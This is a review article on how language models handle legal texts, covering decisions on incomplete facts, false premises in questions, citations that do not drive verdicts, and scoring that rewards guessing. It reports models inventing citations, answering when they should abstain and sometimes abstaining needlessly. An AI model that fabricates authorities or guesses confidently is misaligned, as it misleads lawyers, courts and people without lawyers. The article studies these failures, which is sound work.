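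The researchers gave four AI systems the relevant statutes and official guidance. With all the facts present, the systems were right 84% to 90% of the time. When facts were missing, they correctly declined to decide in only 15% of cases on average, ranging from 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's NotebookLM to 30% for GPT-5.2. Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. The prompt asked for a "clear determination", which may have encouraged the systems to decide. The test also does not show what the systems assumed about the missing facts, so some of the denials may reflect a view that a claimant who has not proved a point should lose.

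A model could avoid the problem by asking a question, but models rarely do. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could recognise ambiguous general-knowledge questions when asked to judge them, yet 80% to 95% of their responses simply gave an answer. Models also don't always ask well when they have to. *LexPilot* (2026) tested them on consultations with laypeople about Chinese civil cases, using a prompt that required a clarifying question. Even with two attempts at each consultation, the best model, Claude Opus 5, failed in 25.83% of consultations to ask a single relevant question answerable from the case facts.

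People without lawyers are the most exposed to these errors. A lawyer knows which facts matter legally and is likely to include them. Someone facing eviction may not know that the date or form of a notice matters, so they may not mention it or notice that the model has assumed it. Lou and Shin cite a survey in which American federal judges and court clerks said that filings by unrepresented people often omit material information or bury it in a long narrative. They also cite an experiment in which laypeople reported the relevant details less effectively than lawyers when drafting claims from the same facts.

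About three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed each year in American state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer, according to figures that Lou and Shin collect. They combine evidence about how such people write with evidence about how models handle poor input, but they did not test prompts from real litigants. Their argument is still a strong reason to distrust scores from tests whose questions lawyers have tidied up.

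### Mistakes in the question

A user can also give the model a false fact. Someone who asks which article of a statute sets a deadline assumes that one does. If none does, a model that accepts the assumption still has to name one. Lou and Shin consider this the most worrying outcome for people without lawyers, and probably the most common.

*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) tested three freely available models on two data protection laws, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its Saudi counterpart, without giving them the text of either. Some questions paired a real article with the wrong subject. One asked whether Article 20 of the GDPR governs the reporting of data breaches, when it covers a person's right to move data between services. The models accepted the wrong pairing in 19.2% of 52 responses and rejected it in 63.5%. They confirmed correct pairings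 only 57.7% of the time, so they were not just agreeing with whatever the question stated.

The models did worse when a question presupposed that an answer existed. The Saudi law leaves certain deadlines, such as the 72 hours for reporting a breach, to separate regulations. When Alrajeh asked which article of the law itself set them, six of nine responses named an article, even though the prompt offered "no such article" as an option. In two of four responses, the models also described the supposed content of an article that Saudi Arabia had repealed.

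These samples are tiny, but a larger comparison in the same study helps explain the results. On questions with no valid answer, the models correctly abstained 89% of the time for the GDPR and 50% for the Saudi law. When Alrajeh asked them directly which article covered a subject, they were right 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR and 7% to 40% for the Saudi law. A model without much reliable information about a statute has little basis for rejecting a false claim about it, so false premises are probably most dangerous in the areas of law where models are least accurate.

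### Arguing for an assigned side

Lawyers often ask for a brief that supports their client rather than a neutral summary. Telling a model to argue for the plaintiff makes it more likely to write text that favours the plaintiff, whether or not the record supports it, so the instruction could plausibly lower faithfulness. There is little evidence on whether it does. A direct test would give a model the same record twice, ask once for a neutral memo and once for a brief, and count the unsupported statements in each. The three-ply test does not allow this comparison because all its prompts required the model to argue for both sides.

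*Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień, 2026) compared assigning models a side with prompting neutrally, but it measured the accuracy of verdicts. One copy of GPT-5-mini argued as plaintiff that the answer to a question was "yes", another argued as defendant that it was "no", and a third decided as judge. Across 1,250 questions, four-fifths of them legal, the judge scored about the same as a single neutral call. When the judge and the neutral call disagreed, the judge was right 47% of the time.

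Every question had a yes-or-no answer, so one of the two advocates always had to defend the wrong answer. Those arguments would be a good place to look for invented support, but Steging and colleagues scored only the final answers. They note that justifications in all their set-ups sometimes mentioned things absent from the source text.

*Thomson* comes closer to isolating the effect of a drafting order. It presents 401 scenarios involving overruled cases both as requests for advice and as instructions to draft a passage that relies on the overruled case. The difference between a model's scores on the two forms would measure the effect of the instruction. However, a model might resist an order to use a particular overruled case more easily than an order to argue for one side, because it can identify exactly what is wrong with the first.

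### Details lost in long records

A model can also fail to use a fact that the record contains. According to Lou and Shin's summary, *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024) found that models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a long prompt and much worse when it was in the middle. If the same holds for a trial transcript, a summary is most likely to omit testimony from the middle days.

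Lou and Shin ran a small test of this on law. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams and added sentences describing beautiful scenery, either around the questions or scattered through them. The accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell, although the added sentences were unrelated to law and should have been easy to ignore. Lou and Shin present the test as a demonstration, and the models are old. Irrelevant details in a real account of a dispute would be harder to separate from the material ones.

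A model can also revert to its memorised answer when the fact it was given is far from the question. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens of text on plant cells between the false statement about a capital and the question. In some models this reduced the share of answers that followed the context, by as much as 28 percentage points in the Qwen3 family and 39 in Ministral-3. In other models the share rose. Where it fell, the memorised answer became more likely as the statement lost influence, because the model still had to write something.

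A model can also keep a detail but put it in the wrong place. Most of the errors in the three-ply test were misattributed factors of this kind. The test's triples were all about the same length, so it does not show whether such errors become more common as records get longer.

### Whether the cited authority mattered

A citation can be real, accurate and relevant, and still have had no effect on the conclusion it appears to support. Researchers also use "faithfulness" to mean that the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its answer, which is different from faithfulness to a source. For example, a model might conclude from the facts alone that a prison violated an inmate's rights, and then accurately quote a human rights treaty in support. The quotation would be faithful to the treaty, but the explanation would misrepresent how the model reached its conclusion.

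This matters more for an automated decision on benefits than for a brief. A judge can assess a brief on its merits whatever produced it, but a person affected by a benefits decision must know the actual reason for it before they can contest it.

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether models' verdicts depend on the authorities they name. They used seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, including one built for legal reasoning. They prompted each model to reason step by step, name the authority it relied on and give a verdict. They then kept the facts fixed, swapped the authority for an unrelated one and compared the two written verdicts. For instance, they asked whether the facts of a European Court of Human Rights case showed a violation of Article 8, which protects private and family life, and then whether the same facts showed a violation of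 Article 3, which prohibits torture.

The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs across the tasks, but their verdicts changed much less consistently. The table gives the range across models for the main swap in each task.

| Task | What the researchers swapped | Verdicts that changed | Verdicts that changed when the correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | Treaty article | 31.0–58.6% | 21.4–53.3% |
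| US Supreme Court opinions | Area of law | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | Contractual obligation | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
| Choosing a case's holding | Name of the cited case | 0.0–21.7% | Not tested |

In the third column, a verdict that stays the same after a swap may still be correct, because the facts can lead to the same answer under both authorities. If a prison neither invaded an inmate's privacy nor mistreated him, "no violation" is correct under both articles. Sadhu and colleagues therefore ran the test on cases in which the correct answers differ, and the last column shows the results. A model that applied each authority correctly would change its verdict in all of these cases, but the models did so in only 21% to 67% of them.

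That answers the objection, but it doesn't prove that the models ignored the authority. If a model gives the same verdict when the correct answers differ, one of its two verdicts must be wrong, but it may have used the article and misapplied it. This is a real possibility because the models' accuracy on the human rights cases ranged from 48% to 89%.

The objection is strongest for the last task, in which the model reads an excerpt from an opinion and chooses the holding of a case the opinion cites. The researchers replaced the case's name with "Doe v. Roe" and changed nothing else. The excerpt may contain enough to identify the holding without the name, in which case the answer should stay the same.

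Some of the changes in verdict are also unrelated to authority. Rewording the human rights question without altering its meaning changed 14% to 23% of verdicts. Replacing the article with a placeholder that has no legal standing changed 10% to 52%, and for both Qwen3 models the placeholder changed more verdicts than the real swap did.

Sadhu and colleagues also examined the models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. They used these numbers to estimate which verdict the model favoured at the end of each sentence, and looked for the point after which the estimate stopped changing. The estimate never settled before the model had named the authority. But the models usually named it in their first sentence, and the first estimate was made at the end of that sentence, so the method could hardly have found anything else. The hidden states therefore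 give no independent evidence that the authority influenced the verdict.

The samples were small, with 30 cases for most conditions and 10 to 12 for the confidentiality agreements whose correct answers differ. For Qwen3-14B, the 31% rate on human rights cases has a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 48%. Swapping the article also changes the question the model must answer, so the test cannot fully separate the influence of the authority from that of the question. The prompt required the models to name an authority, so the results do not show how often they would cite one without being told to.

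## Why models answer when they should stop

Several of the tests described so far told models to stop when they had too little to go on, and many models answered anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a general explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, produces false statements even if all the training text is true. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but developers compare models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

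Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, worked at Georgia Tech. In April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It keeps the argument and adds an experiment.

### From classification errors to false statements

Pretraining adjusts a model until it gives high probability to text like its training data. A model could avoid all errors by answering every question with "I don't know", but it would predict text very badly. Kalai and colleagues ask how often a model that predicts well must produce errors.

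They compare writing with a simpler task, which they call Is-It-Valid. The test-taker sees one statement at a time and labels it valid or an error. Half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are random picks from all the plausible errors. A language model can take this test because it gives every statement a probability. If there are |E| plausible errors, the model labels a statement valid when its probability is above 1/|E|. The 2025 preprint proves that

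err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is its error rate on the Is-It-Valid test.
- |V| is the number of valid statements.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it labels valid and the share of real text that those statements make up.

The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. If the model labels a false statement valid, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The same statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, because half of the test is divided equally among the errors. The model therefore generates such statements at least twice as often as they appear in the test.

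The model can also label a true statement an error, which means it gives the statement too little probability. If δ is small, the total probability below the cutoff is about right, so the missing probability must go to other statements below the cutoff. Nearly all of those are false when false statements far outnumber true ones.

Suppose a model must name a stranger's birthday without knowing anything about it. It gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, and so labels every date an error. That label is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. Here δ is zero, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, just below the 364/365 error rate of a random guess.

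Pretraining keeps δ small because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better just by rescaling its probabilities. The errors then have the same causes as in any classifier. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. In other cases, the model represents the problem badly. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, partly because models process text as tokens rather than letters. False statements in the training data also cause errors.

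### Facts seen once, and obscure court decisions

Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific bound for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. The error rate after pretraining is at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once, minus small corrections. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. For a billion training examples about dates, the corrections total about one percentage point, plus δ.

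The bound depends on facts the model has seen because it is based on a statistical method from Alan Turing, which uses the number of items that appear only once in a sample to estimate how much of the population the sample missed. If many birthdays appear only once in the training data, many others probably do not appear at all, and the model can only guess those. The theorem would hold even for a model that perfectly remembered every fact it saw once.

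Thousands of opinions, textbooks and articles discuss *Miranda v. Arizona*, while a trial court's ruling that nobody appealed may appear in one text or none. The argument implies that a model will be much less reliable on rarely mentioned rulings. A decision's date, volume and page number are as arbitrary as a birthday, but its holding is more predictable because courts usually apply settled rules. A model can therefore often guess how a typical case came out. That could make a wrong holding harder to notice, since it will tend to be one that a court might well have reached.

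The bound probably understates the problem for lawyers. It assumes that people ask about facts as often as the training text mentions them, but a lawyer already knows the leading cases and is more likely to need help with obscure ones.

Missing facts cannot be the whole explanation, though. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in *Nature* that references to publications tend to appear many times in training data, on authors' pages and in other works, yet models are notorious for inventing them. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The same is likely true of case citations, which later opinions and legal databases repeat. Alrajeh's finding that models recalled the GDPR's articles far better than those of the Saudi law could reflect either missing facts or unreliable storage.

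### When a guess pays

So far the argument covers only pretraining. The rest of it concerns the tests that developers use to compare finished models. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Abstaining scores 0, so any guess with a chance of being right is better.

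Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. Abstaining still scores 0. The expected score of an answer becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so a model gains by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and at t = 0.9 it is 0.9/0.1 = 9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the first of these as 2.)

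| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer at the first threshold and abstain at the second. The prompt has to state the penalty, because the threshold depends on it. The *Nature* version calls this an open rubric. It also gives an equivalent rule in which a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. If t is 0.75, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

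Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining.

Results from two OpenAI models show how such scoring can mislead. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8% and abstained on the rest. o4-mini is the better model by accuracy alone, but if each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, it would score about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

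When told that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's. It answered about 62 more questions in every hundred but got only about six more right, so it had mostly been right to abstain before.

### Training after pretraining

Developers do not train directly on most leaderboards, but two common kinds of later training can create the same incentive.

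In preference training, raters, who may be people or other models, compare pairs of responses. A reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Three fluent paragraphs of case law immediately look more helpful than "I found no authority on this point", but a rater has to look up the cases to find out whether the paragraphs are true. If raters skip that step, the training rewards the full answer whether or not the cases support it.

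WildBench is the only one of the ten benchmarks that might give some credit for abstaining, but its grading instructions also favor flawed answers over unhelpful ones. The grader, a language model, is supposed to give 3 or 4 out of 10 to a response that does not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a "fair" response with factual errors or hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference training reduces some kinds of error, such as repeating conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters are likely to recognise these errors, but few would recognise an invented holding from an obscure case. Some researchers now build reward models that give credit for justified abstention.

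The other kind is reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. The model makes several attempts at a question, a program checks them, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. Suppose that out of eight attempts, one is a lucky guess that is right, five are wrong and two are "I don't know". If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, the average reward is 1/8. A common method raises the probability of attempts above the average and lowers that of attempts below it. The lucky guess becomes more likely, while the wrong answers and the abstentions become less likely by the same amount per attempt. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average of 0, so the question doesn't change the model. This training therefore never rewards abstaining, even when no answer was possible.

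How far this habit carries over from mathematics to law has to be tested. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* that large evaluations have found that extended reasoning does not reliably make models better at abstaining.

There is also some evidence that later training damages calibration. The 2025 preprint reproduces OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. According to the summary of a talk by Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, this happens because "I don't know" is penalised as heavily as an error. The charts cannot confirm that cause, because GPT-4 had to choose one of four options and could not abstain.

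### Signals inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computations, has found that these computations often distinguish what the model knows from what it does not, even when the model answers a question it should decline.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced computations in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found "default" circuits that make the model decline to answer, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* reports. When a question concerns something the model has learned about, other features suppress these circuits and the model answers. These features can also suppress the circuits when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact, and the model may then hallucinate.

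This misfire could be especially likely with case names. Many combine a state or the word "State" with a common surname, so a model may treat a name such as *State v. Lopez* as familiar even if it has learned nothing about that decision. Nobody appears to have tested this in law.

Ferrando (2024), in *Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models*, found a related signal using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recurring patterns. Some of these patterns indicate whether the model recognises an athlete or a film. By changing them, Ferrando could make a model refuse questions about things it did know, so the patterns influence whether the model answers.

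Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions, questions about a passage, and questions that require combining several documents. Some questions had no answer, and for others the researchers had removed a document needed to answer them. Just before the model wrote its first word, they compared its highest score for a word that would begin an abstention with its highest score for any other word. The difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time.

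Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, this margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time on average. But it still favoured answering on 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the decision whether to answer or abstain to a small set of components, typically about 5% of those in a model. In their account, components that promote answering act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse that decision. They tested this by amplifying each group by up to three times.

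| Components amplified | Answered unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Those promoting answers | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Those promoting abstention | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Each change reduced one error and increased the other by a similar amount. In the first row, these models' unnecessary abstentions were about as common as answers they should have withheld, although a small model that abstains on an answerable general-knowledge question may not know the answer.

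The account of early and late components is less certain than the existence of the signal. When Nguyen and colleagues disabled the components that supposedly promote answering, the models changed from abstaining to answering (31.7%) far more often than from answering to abstaining (3.4%). They call this counterintuitive and conclude that these components also help separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

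A small classifier trained on these components was right about whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margin. It cut unnecessary abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. If the test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as the reported figures imply, answers that should have been withheld fell much less, from about 30% to about 25%. The method therefore mostly recovered answers that the models had withheld unnecessarily. That is useful, but it would do less to keep unsupported citations out of a brief. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots do not have.

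### Are some errors unavoidable?

Kalai and Vempala proved in an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, that a calibrated pretrained model must get some arbitrary facts wrong, regardless of its architecture or how clean its data is. Others have argued more broadly that hallucinations are inevitable.

The 2025 preprint argues that hallucinations are inevitable only for calibrated pretrained models. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers could say "I don't know" to anything they didn't cover. It would never hallucinate, but this would not contradict the theorem because its δ, or miscalibration, would be large. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, likewise says that "language models can abstain when uncertain."

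The program in this example avoids errors by doing so little that it is nearly useless. The preprint cites work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A legal brief consists largely of new sentences about new facts, so a lawyer cannot use a model that only repeats a fixed list.

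Abstention also prevents only those errors that the model is unsure about. A model that is wrongly 95% confident that China's current Civil Code governs an older dispute will answer even with a penalty of 9 for wrong answers.

### Would new grading be enough?

Kalai and colleagues show that the usual scoring rewards guessing, but they don't measure how much guessing it causes. That would require training the same model under the usual scoring and under scoring that doesn't reward guessing, which they don't do in either version of the paper. OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini is some evidence that developers can resist the incentive, since the model abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions and had lower accuracy than o4-mini as a result.

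The *Nature* experiment tests the narrower claim that better scoring would favour methods for reducing hallucination. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the answers were inconsistent. The table gives each model's average score without and with this check.

| Model | Accuracy | Penalty of 1, not stated in the prompt | Penalty of 1, stated in the prompt |
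|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score that included a penalty. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helped with an open rubric and no penalty, but in that condition they had the model pick the better answer when its answers disagreed, instead of abstaining. The result therefore does not show that a model can abstain without lowering its score when only accuracy counts.

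In the same experiment, stating a penalty was not enough to make the models judge their own confidence accurately. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering. They generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but still far too little. They had presumably not been trained under such rules, so training them that way might work better.

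Some developers already penalise errors. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. Kalai and colleagues consider this arguably better than the usual scoring, but not right for every use. A lawyer, for example, would want a higher threshold for citations in a court filing.

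Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics also differ from ordinary use, because users rarely state a confidence threshold. A lawyer who asks for a brief expects the model to treat a false citation as a serious error without being told. A model could do well on tests that state the penalty for a wrong answer and still guess when the prompt doesn't mention one.

The theory also does not explain every failure to stop. In the three-ply test, for example, the model did not have to guess at a missing fact. Training on questions that always have an answer might have made it more likely to argue, but the scoring result does not prove that.

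Confidence thresholds are also harder to apply to long documents. The preprint suggests counting a response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, though it notes that degrees of error would be more natural. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is only 36%, so a model with a 75% threshold for the whole brief should refuse to write it, even though each citation on its own would pass the 90% threshold.

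## Checking a legal text claim by claim

The three-ply test was easy to mark because each argument named factors that a program could compare with a list. An ordinary memo or brief has no such list, so to measure its faithfulness someone has to work out what it asserts, find the source for each assertion and compare the two.

### From a paragraph to a score

Automated methods usually extract the claims, check each one against the source and combine the results. Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems*, compared several at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. They took answers that lawyers had verified against the retrieved documents and had GPT-4o alter them subtly. In one answer, the duty to preserve documents ends with the litigation or when the party no longer expects any. GPT-4o changed the second condition to the party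 filing a motion to dismiss. The other sentences are unchanged, so a comparison of the whole answer with its source could easily miss the error. The best method scored 0.8 out of 1 on a measure that gives sound and altered answers equal weight.

Here is how the procedure works on an invented appeal over unpaid rent. The court found that the tenant, Reyes, reported a broken boiler in writing on January 3 and stopped paying rent on January 12. The landlord repaired the boiler on February 20. The court held that a tenant may withhold rent only after giving the landlord 14 days to make the repair, so Reyes had to pay. A model summarises the decision like this:

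> Reyes reported the broken boiler in writing on January 3. She stopped paying rent nine days later. The landlord repaired the boiler on February 20. The court held that she could withhold the rent.

This text splits into four claims. Each has to make sense on its own, so the second sentence becomes "Reyes stopped paying rent on January 12." The checker then looks for a passage that supports each claim and gives a verdict.

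| Claim | Relevant passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reyes reported the boiler in writing on January 3 | Finding about her notice | Supported |
| Reyes stopped paying rent on January 12 | Finding about the rent | Supported |
| The landlord repaired the boiler on February 20 | Finding about the repair | Supported |
| The court held that Reyes could withhold the rent | The 14-day rule and the order to pay | Contradicted |

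Two other verdicts are possible. If the last sentence were "A tenant may withhold rent after reporting a fault in writing," the opinion would only partly support it, because the sentence omits the 14-day condition. If the summary added that Reyes had a baby at home, the opinion would neither support nor contradict that claim. Many tests have no "partly supported" label, which is a drawback in law, where a lawyer can overstate a holding just by dropping a condition.

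Longer sentences are harder to split. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) had a model split answers about contracts that lawyers had already split by hand. The model produced 1,964 pieces, compared with the lawyers' 2,144. Differences in splitting accounted for 34 of the model's 212 errors in labelling the pieces.

A fact-checking system can find the right passage and still reach the wrong verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on 293 general claims. When relevant evidence was easy to find, the system wrongly reported a lack of evidence for 34 claims, though it had all the evidence it needed for 33 of them. The model abstained on 15 of those 33, and the program's validation rules overturned a definite verdict on the other 18. When the system had to search full collections, accuracy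 fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. Checking a legal citation should usually be closer to the easy condition, since the citation identifies the opinion to read.

The last step is to combine the verdicts into a score. The simplest is the share of supported claims, here 75%, which is too high for a summary that gets the outcome backwards. A lawyer relying on that summary might tell another tenant to stop paying after nine days. Giving the conclusion more weight lowers the score. If the conclusion counts as much as six details, the summary earns 3 of 9 points, one for each correct detail. The table compares this error with a wrong repair date, which would not have changed the outcome.

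| Scoring rule | Only the conclusion is wrong | Only the repair date is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All claims count equally | 75% | 75% |
| The conclusion counts as 3 details | 50% | 83% |
| The conclusion counts as 6 details | 33% | 89% |
| Every claim must be right | Fail | Fail |

The scoring rule has a large effect on results. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 US legal research questions and graded the answers against criteria written by lawyers. Each criterion was worth one to three points, with three for the central conclusion. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the points, but it met every criterion with valid sources on only 42.9% of the questions. These criteria test correctness and completeness rather than faithfulness to a given text, but the scoring problem is the same. Requiring every claim to be right suits a court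 filing, where one false authority can bring a sanction. It is less useful for comparing drafts, because it doesn't distinguish a draft with one error from a draft with ten.

### Three checks for a citation

A legal citation contains several claims. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The case is in volume 997 of "F.2d", a series of published opinions. It starts on page 762, and the passage the lawyer relies on is on page 767.

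Checking a citation means confirming that the case exists, that any quoted words appear in the opinion, and that the opinion supports the claim. Only the third check requires legal reading. A program can do the first by looking up the volume and page and comparing the case name. It can do the second by searching the opinion for the quoted words, allowing for the brackets and ellipses that lawyers use to mark changes. Both checks are reliable if the program has a complete database and the full text of the opinion, but free sources often lack one or the other.

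Liu and colleagues collected federal appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT. They extracted 27,949 distinct citations using CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. CourtListener had no record of 2,854 of them, about 10%, mostly because these used the numbering systems of Westlaw or its competitor Lexis. Nearly all were presumably genuine, so a program that treated every missing citation as fabricated would wrongly flag about one citation in ten.

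The researchers then built a benchmark of 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 excerpts from the briefs and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 texts were statements of holdings that language models had written for an earlier study, and 258 of these were wrong. The full set contains 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them with errors. On a test portion of 390 texts, models searched CourtListener and the web and marked suspected errors. The table shows the share of each kind of error that three of the models found.

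| Check | Error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | No such case | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Existence | Name and number belong to different cases | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Quotation | One or two words changed | 95.2% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Quotation or support | Wrong page | 52.8% | 18.9% | 50.9% |
| Support | Case does not support the point | 83.2% | 60.3% | 48.9% |

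The nonexistent cases were easy to spot because the researchers placed them in series of law reports that do not exist. Mismatched names are a fairer test, and GPT-5 caught all of those too. The poor results on page numbers are partly a data problem, since about a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

Missed errors matter most when checking support, and even GPT-5 missed about one in six. Only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained an error, and the share would probably be lower in ordinary filings, which contain fewer errors than the benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, was correct on 76.1% of the passages it flagged but found only 62.8% of the errors overall, compared with 84.4% for GPT-5. A lawyer checking one brief might accept GPT-5's false alarms to catch more errors, but a court clerk screening hundreds of filings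 might not.

Some apparent false alarms turned out to be real mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the briefs, and the researchers added these to the answer key. One brief misquoted an opinion's phrase "so abstract and sweeping" as "so theoretical and broad." Another cited *Fuentes v. Shervin* instead of *Fuentes v. Shevin*.

Full briefs would be harder to check than these excerpts, which had a median of two citations. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had over 1,000 citations. GPT-5 already reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of the test texts.

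### Invented citations across ChatGPT generations

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether newer models invent fewer citations. They reverse-engineered 92 prompts from real filings with AI errors, each asking for a legal document with supporting cases. They gave the prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match its volume and page.

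The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a GPT-4o release in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. That rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). These rates are minimums, because the count leaves out real cases cited for points they do not support.

Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited more than 500 times in other decisions, compared with 105 times for one GPT-4o release. Models are less reliable on rarely mentioned facts, so obscure cases should produce more errors. Obscurity alone cannot explain the later rise in errors, though, because GPT-4o cited the most obscure cases and had the lowest error rate.

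The experiment does not identify the cause of that rise, and GPT-5.1 is no longer current. The experiment does show that a newer model can be worse at this than an older one, so firms need to test each new version.

### Altered claims about real opinions

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested the support check on its own by giving models the opinion. Seven models each read a full decision of the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, and one claim about it, written like the bracketed notes lawyers put after a case name. The models had to label the claim as supported, refuted or not found.

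The decisions dated from 2024 and 2025. A model wrote 849 accurate claims about 85 of them, imitating examples from real briefs, and then produced false versions. It created refuted claims by swapping names, reversing the outcome, changing a condition or attributing the majority's holding to a dissenting judge. For not-found claims, it added a precedent the court never mentioned, a minor detail such as the length of a sentence, or an argument the court had supposedly declined to address. The final set had 3,396 claims, about half refuted, a quarter accurate and a quarter not found.

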